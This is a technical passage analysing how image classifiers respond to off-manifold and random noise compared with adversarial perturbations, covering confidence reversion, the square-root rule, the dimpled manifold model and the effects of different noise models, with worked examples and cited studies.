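A large eigenvalue can come from steep logits as well as from low confidence. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p₁p₂ times the squared length of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The median for static, about 14.8, could therefore come from evenly split probabilities and a gradient of length 7.7, or from a confidence of 99.75% and a gradient of length 77. With the gradient's length held at 7.7, raising the confidence to 99.9987% would lower the eigenvalue to the median for digits.

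Hein and colleagues' MNIST results don't settle which explanation is right. Their network's confidence averaged 46.3% on blurred noise, which suggests that confidence drops far from the digits. But half of their uniform static images, the kind Tron and Fioresi used, reached 99.9% confidence when scaled by a factor of 1.5 or less, so the network may have been quite confident in them before scaling.

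### Predictions that revert to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often become less confident as inputs move away from the training data. The paper compared the predictions with the optimal constant solution, the best prediction for a network that must ignore its input. Under cross-entropy loss, this is the frequency of each class in the training set, so with ten equally common classes it gives each class 10%.

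"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments on eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as sketches in place of photographs and artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. The experiments measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by training a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data. The trend appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions.

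Kang and colleagues' plots for noisy CIFAR-10 cars show the average prediction, which could mislead because a network that assigned each car to a random class with full confidence would also average 10% per class. But they also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the constant prediction for each image and then averaged the results, which distinguishes confident but scattered guesses from even splits. With ten equally common classes, a fully confident prediction has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, and an even split has a divergence of zero.

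Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's later layers. Each layer multiplies its features by a weight matrix and adds a list of constants, the biases. On training inputs, the features lie largely in the few directions to which the weight matrix responds strongly. On unfamiliar inputs, the features lie less in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer, the output was close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average loss on the training data. They saw the same shrinking in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

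The signal has to shrink a lot before confidence collapses. If a digit's logit is 10 above each of the other nine and the biases favour no class, the confidence is 99.96%. It falls to 69% if the signal shrinks to 30% of its original size, and to 23% if it shrinks to 10%. A partial loss of signal could therefore explain why Hein and colleagues found lower confidence on noise than on test images, but still well above an even split.

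*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives an even split under stronger assumptions, namely neural collapse and a final layer without biases. Neural collapse is a late stage of training in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean. The paper defines a set of inputs as out of distribution if their features satisfy an orthogonality condition, and proves that the condition holds exactly when the network's average output over the set is an even split. Whether noise meets the condition is still an empirical question, and an average over many inputs can again hide confident individual predictions.

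### Distance and direction

Hein and colleagues' theorem and Kang and colleagues' findings can both hold for the same network, although they seem to conflict. For their theory, Kang and colleagues analyse idealised ReLU networks with no biases in the hidden layers and inputs of bounded length. They prove that, with enough depth and width, training makes each layer respond mainly to a single direction, so features outside that direction produce a very small output. They also show that a bias added at the end of the network depends only on the labels of the training points closest to the decision boundary. If these labels are balanced, the bias favours neither class.

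In a network without hidden biases, doubling the input also doubles the signal. The classifier can therefore become more certain as an input moves farther out in a fixed direction, even if that direction produces little signal. If a noise direction produces a hundredth of the signal that a digit of the same length does, the noise input must be about a hundred times longer than the digit to produce the same logit gap. An input can be that long in an unbounded space, but not within the range of valid images.

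A later paper, *Exactness at Inference* (2026), also argues that both results are correct in their own regimes. It attributes reversion to the bounded outputs of softmax, the limits that normalisation layers place on the features, and the way high-dimensional networks treat distant inputs. Bounded outputs don't explain the difference between the two results, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax probabilities, which can approach one while staying bounded. High dimension alone doesn't explain it either, because the theorem holds in any dimension.

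The argument about normalisation holds for layer normalisation, which divides the features by their own spread and so limits how far the logits can grow. Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training, so a ReLU network stays piecewise linear and the theorem still applies. Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking without normalisation, so normalisation can't be the main cause of reversion.

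*Exactness at Inference* also suggests that reversion may be more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant. This makes sense for a network that predicts a quantity such as a temperature. It applies less well to a classifier that gives each of ten classes 10%, since that output plainly shows that the classifier can't tell them apart.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to reversion. Adversarial inputs produced larger features than clean digits did. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring moved predictions towards the constant, but random bright and dark pixels moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Noise can apparently strengthen the signal if it resembles a feature the network uses.

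### When confidence holds, falls or settles on one class

Confidence stays high if the noise barely changes the gaps between the logits. This happens when the noise moves an input orthogonally off the data manifold, in directions that the classifier's weights map to zero (its kernel). Confidence can also stay high under other noise if the weights barely respond to it, or if the gaps are too large for it to close.

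Confidence falls if the noise shrinks the signal and the biases favour no class. If the training classes are unbalanced, the same shrinking can make the network settle on one class. When 90% of the training images belong to one class, the optimal constant solution (the fixed prediction that minimises average training loss) gives that class a probability of 90%, so a network that reverts to it completely still makes a confident prediction.

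A network can also assign different images to the same class because the noise adds a signal of its own. If the noise has the same overall brightness or texture in each image, the images' features may all shift in a similar direction, and the network then predicts whichever class that direction favours. The theorem predicts near-certainty in almost every direction far enough outside the valid range, but the predicted class may depend on the direction.

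Confidence alone can't distinguish a network that still recognises the original digits from one that gives the same answer to everything. Both can be 99% confident, but on a balanced ten-class test scored with the labels from before noise was added, the first can have an accuracy near 100% while the second has an accuracy of 10%. A network that gives every class equal probability will also be right about 10% of the time, but it is well calibrated because its confidence is also 10%. Noise experiments should therefore record how often the network predicts each class, as well as its average confidence.

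## How off-manifold noise differs from adversarial perturbation

Experimenters add noise to an image to learn how a classifier behaves on typical inputs of some kind, while an attacker looks for a single input, as close as possible to the original image, on which the classifier fails. They therefore choose directions differently. Random noise comes from a distribution fixed in advance, and the noise on an orthogonal path comes from the kernel, where the output does not change. The attacker follows the gradients, along which the output changes fastest. Noise usually has to be plainly visible before it changes many predictions, but an adversarial perturbation can be too faint to see.

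The error rate under noise is the share of noisy inputs that the classifier gets wrong, while the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation is the distance from the image to the nearest misclassified input. Misclassified inputs can lie very close to an image even when random noise almost never produces one.

### A linear example in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose a two-class classifier on the input space of CIFAR-10 has a flat decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely, and an image lies at distance r from it. The shortest perturbation that changes the image's label has length r and points straight at the boundary, along the gradient of the logit gap.

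Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value instead. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The label therefore flips with probability

μ = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. For a flip rate of 1%, r/σ must be 2.33. The other 3,071 components don't affect the label, but they make the noise long. Its typical length is σ√3,072, which is 55.4σ, or about 24r.

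| Perturbation | Typical length | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Step straight at the boundary | r | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = r/2.33 | 24r | 1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = r | 55r | 16% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10r | 554r | 46% |
| Gaussian noise projected onto the boundary's own directions | any | 0% |

The flip rate never passes 50%, because half of all noise vectors point away from the boundary. The last row describes noise in the 3,071 directions parallel to the boundary, which form this classifier's kernel. Projecting noise onto these directions removes the part that causes all the flips, but that part is on average only 1/3,072 of the noise's squared length, so a viewer couldn't tell the projected noise from the original.

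*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the same case with σ = 0.1. The nearest error is 0.23 from the image, while a typical noise vector has length 5.54. In three dimensions, the same noise would have length of only about 0.17, so the large gap between noise and adversarial perturbation comes from high dimension.

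### Curved boundaries and the square-root rule

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general rule. They confine the attacker to a random subspace with m of the n dimensions and look for the shortest perturbation in it that changes the label. For a linear classifier, its length is about

√(n/m) · r

because the subspace captures on average a share m/n of the gradient's squared length. An attacker who can use all n dimensions needs a length of r. Along a single random direction, the required length is of the order of √n · r, or about 55r for CIFAR-10 and 388r for ImageNet. A little freedom helps the attacker a lot, though. With a random 1% of the dimensions, a perturbation of about 10r is enough.

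For nonlinear classifiers, the rule holds if the boundary is nearly flat over the distances that the noise covers. Fawzi and colleagues measure this with the largest balls that fit on either side of the boundary and touch it at a given point. Let R be the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between two classes. A boundary that bends with radius R moves towards or away from its tangent plane by about L²/2R over a sideways distance L. With L = √(n/m) · r, that shift is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (n/m) · r/2. The theorem requires

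R ≥ 5ζ · (n/m) · r

where ζ depends on m and on how probable the guarantee should be, and approaches 1 when m is large. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

The rule can fail completely when the boundary is strongly curved. Suppose an image sits at the centre of a ball of radius r and everything outside the ball belongs to another class. The boundary is then equally close in every direction, so random noise slightly longer than r flips the label every time.

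Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with as little as 1% of the dimensions, the average length of the shortest perturbation was within 10% of the prediction. This is good evidence that these networks' boundaries are fairly flat near real images. It is weaker evidence about purely random noise, because the tests didn't go below 1% of the dimensions and the theorem guarantees the rule for a single direction only under a very strict condition. For n = 3,072 and a guaranteed probability of 80%, ζ is about 1,090, so R would have to be at least 17 million times r. The rule may well hold under much milder conditions, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

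### Adversarial steps and the classifier's leaves

An orthogonal path removes the component of each step that lies in the span of the classifier's gradients, which is the component an attacker wants. Grementieri and Fioresi point out that common attacks leave the original image's data leaf even though they are computed from the gradient, because they use only the sign of each entry in it. Such an attack raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount ε. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, this step changes a linear output the most, but it no longer points along the gradient.

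In the two-input classifier from earlier, the gradient of the logit gap is (3, 4) and its sign vector is (1, 1). The sign vector splits into two parts:

(1, 1) = 0.28 × (3, 4) + (0.16, −0.12)

The component (0.16, −0.12) is a multiple of (4, −3), so it lies in the kernel and moves the input off its leaf without changing the output. Here it makes up only 2% of the step's squared length, but the share can be much larger in high dimensions. If the gradient's entries look like independent Gaussian draws, about 36% of a sign step's squared length lies outside the gradient's direction, nearly all of it in the kernel.

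This argument doesn't cover attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation and follow the gradient itself. Their steps are tangent to the leaf, and in a ReLU network they stay on it until they reach the border of the linear region. These attacks therefore produce adversarial examples on the classifier's own manifold, which may still be almost orthogonal to the data manifold. A claim that adversarial examples are "off the manifold" is unclear unless it specifies which manifold.

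In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron and colleagues use the shape of the leaves to improve an attack. The level sets of the output are like contour lines on a map, and the leaves of Grementieri and Fioresi cross them at right angles. If the contour lines bend, the leaves bend too, and a straight step drifts off the leaf it started on. Tron and colleagues therefore use part of the attacker's length budget for a first step, then correct the direction for the rest. The correction uses the curvature of the local data matrix G, treated as a measure of distance, to estimate how G changes along the first step. They report that on MNIST this fooled the network more often than a single straight step at every budget they tried.

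The improvement shows that the most damaging direction changes within the length of an attack, but it may have little to do with curvature in the technical sense. They also tried the attack on a two-class problem with two inputs, where each leaf that crosses the level sets is a single curve. The curvature tensor in their formula is zero on any curve, so an improvement there must come from how the curve bends through input space. An attack that simply recomputed the gradient after the first step would also account for this bending.

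### Why orthogonal directions are harmless on average and damaging at worst

If the data manifold has few dimensions, random noise is almost entirely orthogonal to it. The most damaging perturbations also seem to be nearly orthogonal to it. Classifiers still withstand a good deal of random noise, which points in a typical orthogonal direction rather than the worst one.

If g is the length of the gradient's component orthogonal to the data manifold, a perturbation of length L aligned with that component changes a linear output by gL. A random orthogonal perturbation of the same length typically changes it by gL/√(n − k), where n is the input dimension and k is the dimension of the manifold. With n = 3,072 and k = 26, the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10, the aligned perturbation typically changes the output about 55 times as much as the random one.

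The worst direction can be nearly orthogonal to the data manifold simply because almost every direction is. If the gradient had no special relation to the manifold, then by the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker restricted to the 3,046 orthogonal directions would need a perturbation of length 1.004r, barely more than the r needed without restriction. One restricted to the 26 tangent directions would need about 11r. Training can shift this balance. In the ordinary network that Bordt and colleagues trained on generated digits, about 31% of the gradient's length was tangent to the manifold. A linear approximation then gives 3.2r for a tangent attack and 1.05r for an orthogonal one, so the orthogonal attack is still much shorter even though the gradient is more aligned with the manifold than a random direction would be.

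### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training makes classifiers more sensitive to perturbations orthogonal to the image manifold than chance would. They picture the images as a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional cube. On their account, the decision boundary lies close to this sheet and runs roughly parallel to it, instead of cutting through it like a vertical wall between cats and dogs, as one would expect. Shallow dimples in the boundary take it just below the cats and just above the dogs.

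A simple formula gives a boundary of this shape. Let x be the position on the sheet and z the height above it, and suppose that the classifier computes

f(x, z) = h(x) + 100z

where h is 1 at cats, −1 at dogs and changes smoothly in between. Positive values of f mean "cat". The boundary lies at z = −h(x)/100, which is 0.01 below every cat and 0.01 above every dog. An attacker can turn a cat into a "dog" by moving it down by slightly more than 0.01. An attack along the sheet has to travel all the way to where h changes sign.

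According to Shamir and colleagues, networks learn such boundaries because a steep slope in z lets them separate the classes with gentle bends. This would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise instead of features of the new class, because they point away from the sheet and not towards the other class's images. It would also explain why the perturbations needed for different images have similar lengths.

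To test this, they estimated the tangent directions of real images with autoencoders and ran attacks restricted to tangent or orthogonal directions. The table gives the average perturbation length as a multiple of the length needed by an unrestricted attack. The "by chance" columns give the values expected from the square-root rule for a gradient with no special relation to the manifold, using the autoencoders' dimensions.

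| Dataset | Tangent attack, measured | Tangent attack, by chance | Orthogonal attack, measured | Orthogonal attack, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The orthogonal attacks are much shorter, as the dimpled account predicts, but chance alone would produce much the same result. Only the CIFAR-10 network resists tangent attacks more than chance would suggest, and the MNIST network is considerably more sensitive to tangent directions than chance would suggest. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation's tangent part was larger than expected on MNIST, and suggest this may be because a linear classifier can already separate the digits well. The experiments on real images therefore give little support to the idea that training is what makes orthogonal attacks short.

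The synthetic experiments are more convincing. Shamir and colleagues mapped 128 random numbers to 3,072 pixel values through a known formula, so the tangent directions were exact. They then divided the length of each adversarial step by the length of its tangent part. This ratio would be 4.9 for a random vector, but it was about 33 when the formula used trigonometric functions and 18 when it used polynomials, so the steps were much closer to orthogonal to the manifold than a random vector would be. With a linear formula, the ratio was 1.0001, so the step lay almost entirely within the data's subspace. Dimples therefore seem to depend on the manifold's curvature.

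### Weights that training never touches

A flat data manifold can produce orthogonal sensitivity in another way, without any dimples. The earlier two-input example showed that gradient descent cannot change a weight on an input that is always zero. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this observation to networks that compute

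N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁ · x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ · x)

The sign of N(x) determines the class. Training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ, and the training data lie in a flat subspace through the origin. As in the two-input example, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to this subspace keeps its random starting value.

With a standard starting scale, the orthogonal part of the gradient at any point of the subspace is then, with high probability, at least

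√(½ × share of hidden units that are active × share of dimensions that are orthogonal)

If half of the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are orthogonal, this is 0.47. If the network's output at an input is 5, a linear estimate then gives an adversarial perturbation about 11 long. An input with 3,072 entries of about 1 has length 55, so the perturbation is a fifth as long as the input. The estimate is rough, since a large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the output keeps changing at the same rate.

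Melamed and colleagues also proved that small label-changing perturbations exist, and that a single direction orthogonal to the subspace can change the label of every input in it, with the sign depending on the predicted class. The proof requires many more orthogonal dimensions than hidden units, so for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. They attribute this limit to the proof technique, and their experiments with deeper networks showed similar behaviour.

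If the sensitivity is left over from the starting weights, shrinking those weights should reduce it without much changing how the network classifies real data. Melamed and colleagues tested this with a three-layer network and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer lengthened the orthogonal attacks but hardly changed the attacks within the subspace. They also proved that weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With ηλ = 0.00005, for example, 50,000 steps would shrink them to about 8% of their starting size.

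In the linear experiment of Shamir and colleagues, the orthogonal part of the step was only about 1.4% as long as the tangent part, which seems to conflict with this result. But the theorem gives a minimum length for the orthogonal part, not its size relative to the tangent part, so the two results are compatible if training made the tangent part of the gradient very large. Differences in the starting weights or in weight decay could also explain the discrepancy.

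Real image manifolds are presumably curved, so a direction orthogonal to the manifold at one image may be tangent to it at another. Training then changes the weights in that direction, so the values left over from initialization can't be the whole explanation. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

### Whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost orthogonally. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image they could make by transforming the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length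 of the perturbation. They found the same on handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

Chance is again a serious alternative explanation. A random perturbation of a 784-pixel image would also be almost orthogonal to a 50-dimensional space, and would move the image away from that space by about 97% of the perturbation's length. The experiments show that adversarial examples are off the manifold, but not that classifiers are especially weak there.

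Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the codes from which a generator produces images. These examples were considerably harder to find, and they altered the image in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8. The researchers regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on test images. In their experiments, more training data made networks more robust to on-manifold attacks but not to attacks that could leave the manifold.

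Kindermans and Staats (2022) ran the cleanest test in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They generated 60-by-60 images of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program can compute the right answer for any curve, so a perturbation that changes the true label doesn't count as an error. Each image depends on the positions of 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600. The network trained on 66 million images, none of them repeated, which rules out a shortage of data as the main cause of any remaining errors.

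| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 98.75% |
| Attack on the pixels, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Most effective attack on the manifold | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, length 0.15, after training with Gaussian noise | 92.84% |

The sizes of the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because one changes pixels and the other changes the generator's code. But Kindermans and Staats tried code changes over a 256-fold range of sizes, and none reduced accuracy below 94.8%. Larger changes often produced a different curve that was easier to classify. The on-manifold errors also tended to occur on hard cases, close to the point where a curve starts or stops crossing itself, whereas the pixel attack worked on both easy and hard curves.

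This is strong evidence that a network can be reliable on a manifold but fragile just outside it. It is less clear how far the result applies to photographs, because nobody can compute their true manifold or labels.

However, Stutz and colleagues report that Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold in a simple synthetic dataset. Kindermans and Staats object that small changes to such abstract data have no visual meaning, so they can't be called imperceptible. Still, this finding and the linear experiment by Shamir and colleagues each show that adversarial examples don't have to leave the manifold.

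Ilyas and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that poses another challenge, which Shamir and colleagues discuss. They perturbed CIFAR-10 training images so that a network classified birds as cats, cats as deer, and so on. They then trained a new network on these images with the wrong labels, so every picture labelled "cat" looked like a bird. The new network still classified many unaltered test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore carry information that also helps with real photographs, which is surprising if they point away from everything real photographs have in common.

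Shamir and colleagues reply that the perturbations move birds above the sheet of images and cats below it. If the new boundary passes just below the raised birds and just above the lowered cats, it has dimples in the same places as the original boundary, and real cats end up on the correct side. But in their sketch, a simpler, flat boundary halfway between the sheet and the raised birds would also classify every altered training image correctly, and it would put every real cat on the wrong side. They would need to explain why training would produce the dimpled boundary instead, and the sketch does not show this.

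### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

The linear example also allows one to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example from the error rate in noise. Solving μ = Φ(−r/σ) for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than expected for networks that make some errors in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary.

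One of their own examples shows how the prediction can fail. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If a flat boundary separated the panda from "indri", about 38% of the noisy images would have received that label. Unless noise produced it very often, the "indri" region must be much narrower than one with a flat boundary, and random noise would seldom land in it.

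Ford and colleagues bound the typical distance from noisy images, as opposed to clean ones, to the nearest error, without assuming anything about the classifier. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy versions, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A flat decision boundary attains this limit. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. To raise that distance to 1, the error rate would have to fall below about 10⁻²³, which is far too low to measure by sampling.

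The inequality doesn't work in reverse, so a low error rate in noise doesn't show that adversarial examples are far away. A thin region of errors can pass close to an image and contain almost no noisy versions of it. The inequality also doesn't apply to noise that an experimenter has projected onto the kernel, because that noise is no longer Gaussian in all directions. In the linear example, projected noise of any length causes no errors, while the nearest adversarial example can be arbitrarily close. The steady confidence on Grementieri and Fioresi's orthogonal paths therefore isn't evidence of adversarial robustness.

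Ford and colleagues also found that training against adversarial perturbations usually made networks more accurate in noise, and that several defences already known to fail against attacks didn't improve accuracy in noise either. But an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise, which they attribute to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Adversarial training doesn't help with every kind of image damage. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and the ordinary one about 85%.

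Kindermans and Staats later studied the same connection with their generated curves and found that training with noise protected their network much better than it had protected the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks of Ford and colleagues. They attribute the difference partly to the amount and quality of their data. The protection weakened when they doubled the width and height of the images and, to keep the change per pixel the same, doubled the length of the attack to 0.30. Accuracy under attack after noise training was then 88.5%, compared with 92.8% for the smaller images. The larger images were still easier to classify without an attack, as test accuracy for a network trained without noise rose to 99.6%.

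## How the results depend on the noise model

A classifier's error rate in noise depends on the noise model (the rule that generates the noise) as well as on the classifier. An experimenter who sets up such a test has to choose:

- the distribution of the values, such as Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white
- the correlation between pixels, which can range from independent static to smooth blotches
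- the size of the noise
- whether each image gets a fresh draw or all images share one fixed pattern
- a projection, if any, such as the removal of tangent directions
- whether to clip the result to the valid brightness range.

### Noise with the same energy can have different effects

Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary between two classes, and let u be the vector of length one that points straight at the boundary. The noise η is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, an n × n table with the variance of each pixel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of pixels elsewhere. The label flips if the noise moves the image more than r along u, that is, if u · η > r. Since u · η is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian values, it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance uᵀΣu. Therefore

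flip probability = Φ(−r/√(uᵀΣu))

For independent noise, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the earlier Φ(−r/σ). The total energy of the noise (its expected squared length) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. The flip probability depends only on the part of this energy along u.

The table compares four kinds of noise on a 28-by-28 image at distance r = 3σ from the boundary. In each case, the noise at every pixel has standard deviation σ, so the total energy is 784σ². One classifier responds to the image's overall brightness, so all entries of u are equal. The other responds to a checkerboard pattern, so the entries of u alternate in sign from pixel to pixel.

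| Noise | Labels flipped, brightness classifier | Labels flipped, checkerboard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every pixel | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| One random value for each 4-by-4 block | 22.7% | 0% |
| The same blocks, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel | 0% | 22.7% |
| One random value for the whole image | 45.7% | 0% |

In the second row, the 16 noise values in a block add up for the brightness classifier, which makes the standard deviation along u four times as large, and cancel for the checkerboard classifier. Correlated noise is not more harmful in general, because the variance along u, uᵀΣu, averages σ² over all directions u, whatever the correlations. But its effect depends far more on the classifier than the effect of independent noise does.

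### Noise from ℓp balls and correlated Gaussian noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove related results for a wider range of noise and for nonlinear classifiers. They calculate how large the noise must be to change the label with a small fixed probability ε, then divide that size by the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

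Franceschi and colleagues draw one family of noise uniformly from ℓp balls, the sets of vectors whose ℓp norm is at most a given radius. The ℓp norm of a vector is (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is ordinary length for p = 2 and approaches the largest absolute entry as p goes to infinity. A uniform draw from an ℓ∞ ball gives independent uniform noise in each entry. For p = 1, a draw has a few large entries and many small ones. They use this as a model of salt-and-pepper noise, but the match is loose because real salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged.

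For a linear classifier with weight vector w, they proved that the ratio is, up to constants that depend only on ε,

n^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p = 2 this ratio is √n, the square-root rule from the comparison with adversarial perturbations. For any p, the smallest adversarial perturbation has ℓp norm |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, where f(x) is the classifier's output, and the Euclidean distance to the boundary is r = |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Multiplying the ratio by the adversarial norm cancels ‖w‖_q, so the critical radius of the noise is of order n^(1/p) · r. A random vector from an ℓp ball of that radius has entries of typical size r for any p.

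A linear classifier therefore tolerates about the same amount of noise per pixel from all these distributions. Based on the covariance formula, this is probably because the noise entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes the variance along u the same for every direction u. The shape of the distribution matters when the classifier relies on very few pixels. If it reads only one, uniform noise with a range smaller than r never flips the label, while Gaussian noise with the same variance sometimes does.

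Franceschi and colleagues assume that w points in a uniformly random direction, which gives a ratio that does not depend on w. For large n, this ratio is about 0.8√n for uniform noise, √n for p = 2 and √(2n ln n) for p = 1. At ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, these are about 310, 388 and 1,900. The ratio for p = 1 is so large because an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can use all of it on the most influential pixel, so it isn't evidence that classifiers resist sparse noise especially well.

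For Gaussian noise scaled to a total energy of one, the ratio is on the order of 1/√(uᵀΣu). At ε = 1.5%, the theorem bounds it between 0.35 and 1.13 times that value. For a two-class linear classifier, the exact factor is 0.46, so the bounds are correct but loose in this case.

Both results extend to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat around the point closest to the image, meaning that it stays between two parallel planes within a region large enough to contain most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the required size of this region includes a factor that depends on how correlated the noise is. With ε = 1.5%, the factor is almost exactly 1 for independent noise on an ImageNet photograph, but about 46 if all the noise lies along a single line. The theorem is therefore least likely to apply to strongly correlated noise.

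Franceschi and colleagues tested the ℓp results on a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and on VGG-19, a deep convolutional network for ImageNet. They fitted one constant on the linear classifier and reused it for VGG-19. The predictions were accurate for both at every p they tried, which is good evidence for the results because nothing was fitted to VGG-19.

The prediction was less accurate when the noise depended on the image. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels, with the same total energy in every image, and measured the critical size for 30,000 photographs. The ratio should have stayed between ½√n and 2√n, but it sometimes exceeded the upper limit for images with many white pixels, meaning the network was more robust than predicted. The reason is probably, as they suggest, that white pixels often belong to the background,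 in which case the direction u is not random relative to the noise.

### One pattern for all images, or a new one for each

If every image gets the same noise pattern, the test contains only one sample of noise, no matter how many images it uses. This was the case when Ma and colleagues applied a single eigenvector to all their images.

Suppose half of the test images lie at distance σ on one side of a flat boundary and half at distance σ on the other. If each image gets independent noise, about 16% of the labels flip, and this figure hardly changes when the test is repeated. If every image gets the same noise pattern, there is a 68% chance that no labels flip and a 32% chance that all the labels on one side do. The expected error is still 16%, but a single run gives either 0% or 50%.

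When noise is added in steps, the noise model also affects how far the input moves. A hundred steps of length 0.1 in a fixed direction move it 10 units, while a hundred steps of the same length in independent random directions typically move it about 1 unit.

### Clipping turns random noise into a systematic shift

Most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel can only get brighter. If it receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and the experimenter clips negative values to zero, its average brightness becomes

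E[max(0, η)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

On average, clipping brightens black pixels and darkens white pixels by the same amount, and it leaves the mean value of mid-grey pixels unchanged. It therefore lowers the contrast of the average noisy image. It also halves the expected squared change at each black pixel.

Clipping makes each black pixel slightly brighter on average, and these small shifts add up across the image. For a digit with 630 black pixels and noise with s = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each black pixel gains 0.12 on average. Together they move the image by 0.12 × √630, or about 3.0, towards a uniformly brighter background. If the decision boundary lies 1 unit away in that direction, unclipped noise flips the label only 0.04% of the time. With clipping, the average shift carries the image well past the boundary, and the random part of the noise has a standard deviation of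 only about 0.18 along this direction. The label therefore flips practically every time, or practically never if the boundary lies in the opposite direction.

Clipping also undoes a projection. Removing the direction (1, 1) from noise on two black pixels leaves noise of the form (a, −a). If a is positive, clipping changes this to (a, 0), and half of its squared length then lies along the removed direction. Noise drawn from a classifier's kernel can therefore change the output after clipping.

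Projecting again after clipping pushes some pixels back out of range. For a fixed set of removed directions, alternating between the two steps converges to an image that satisfies both conditions. But the remaining noise no longer follows the original distribution and may be much weaker.

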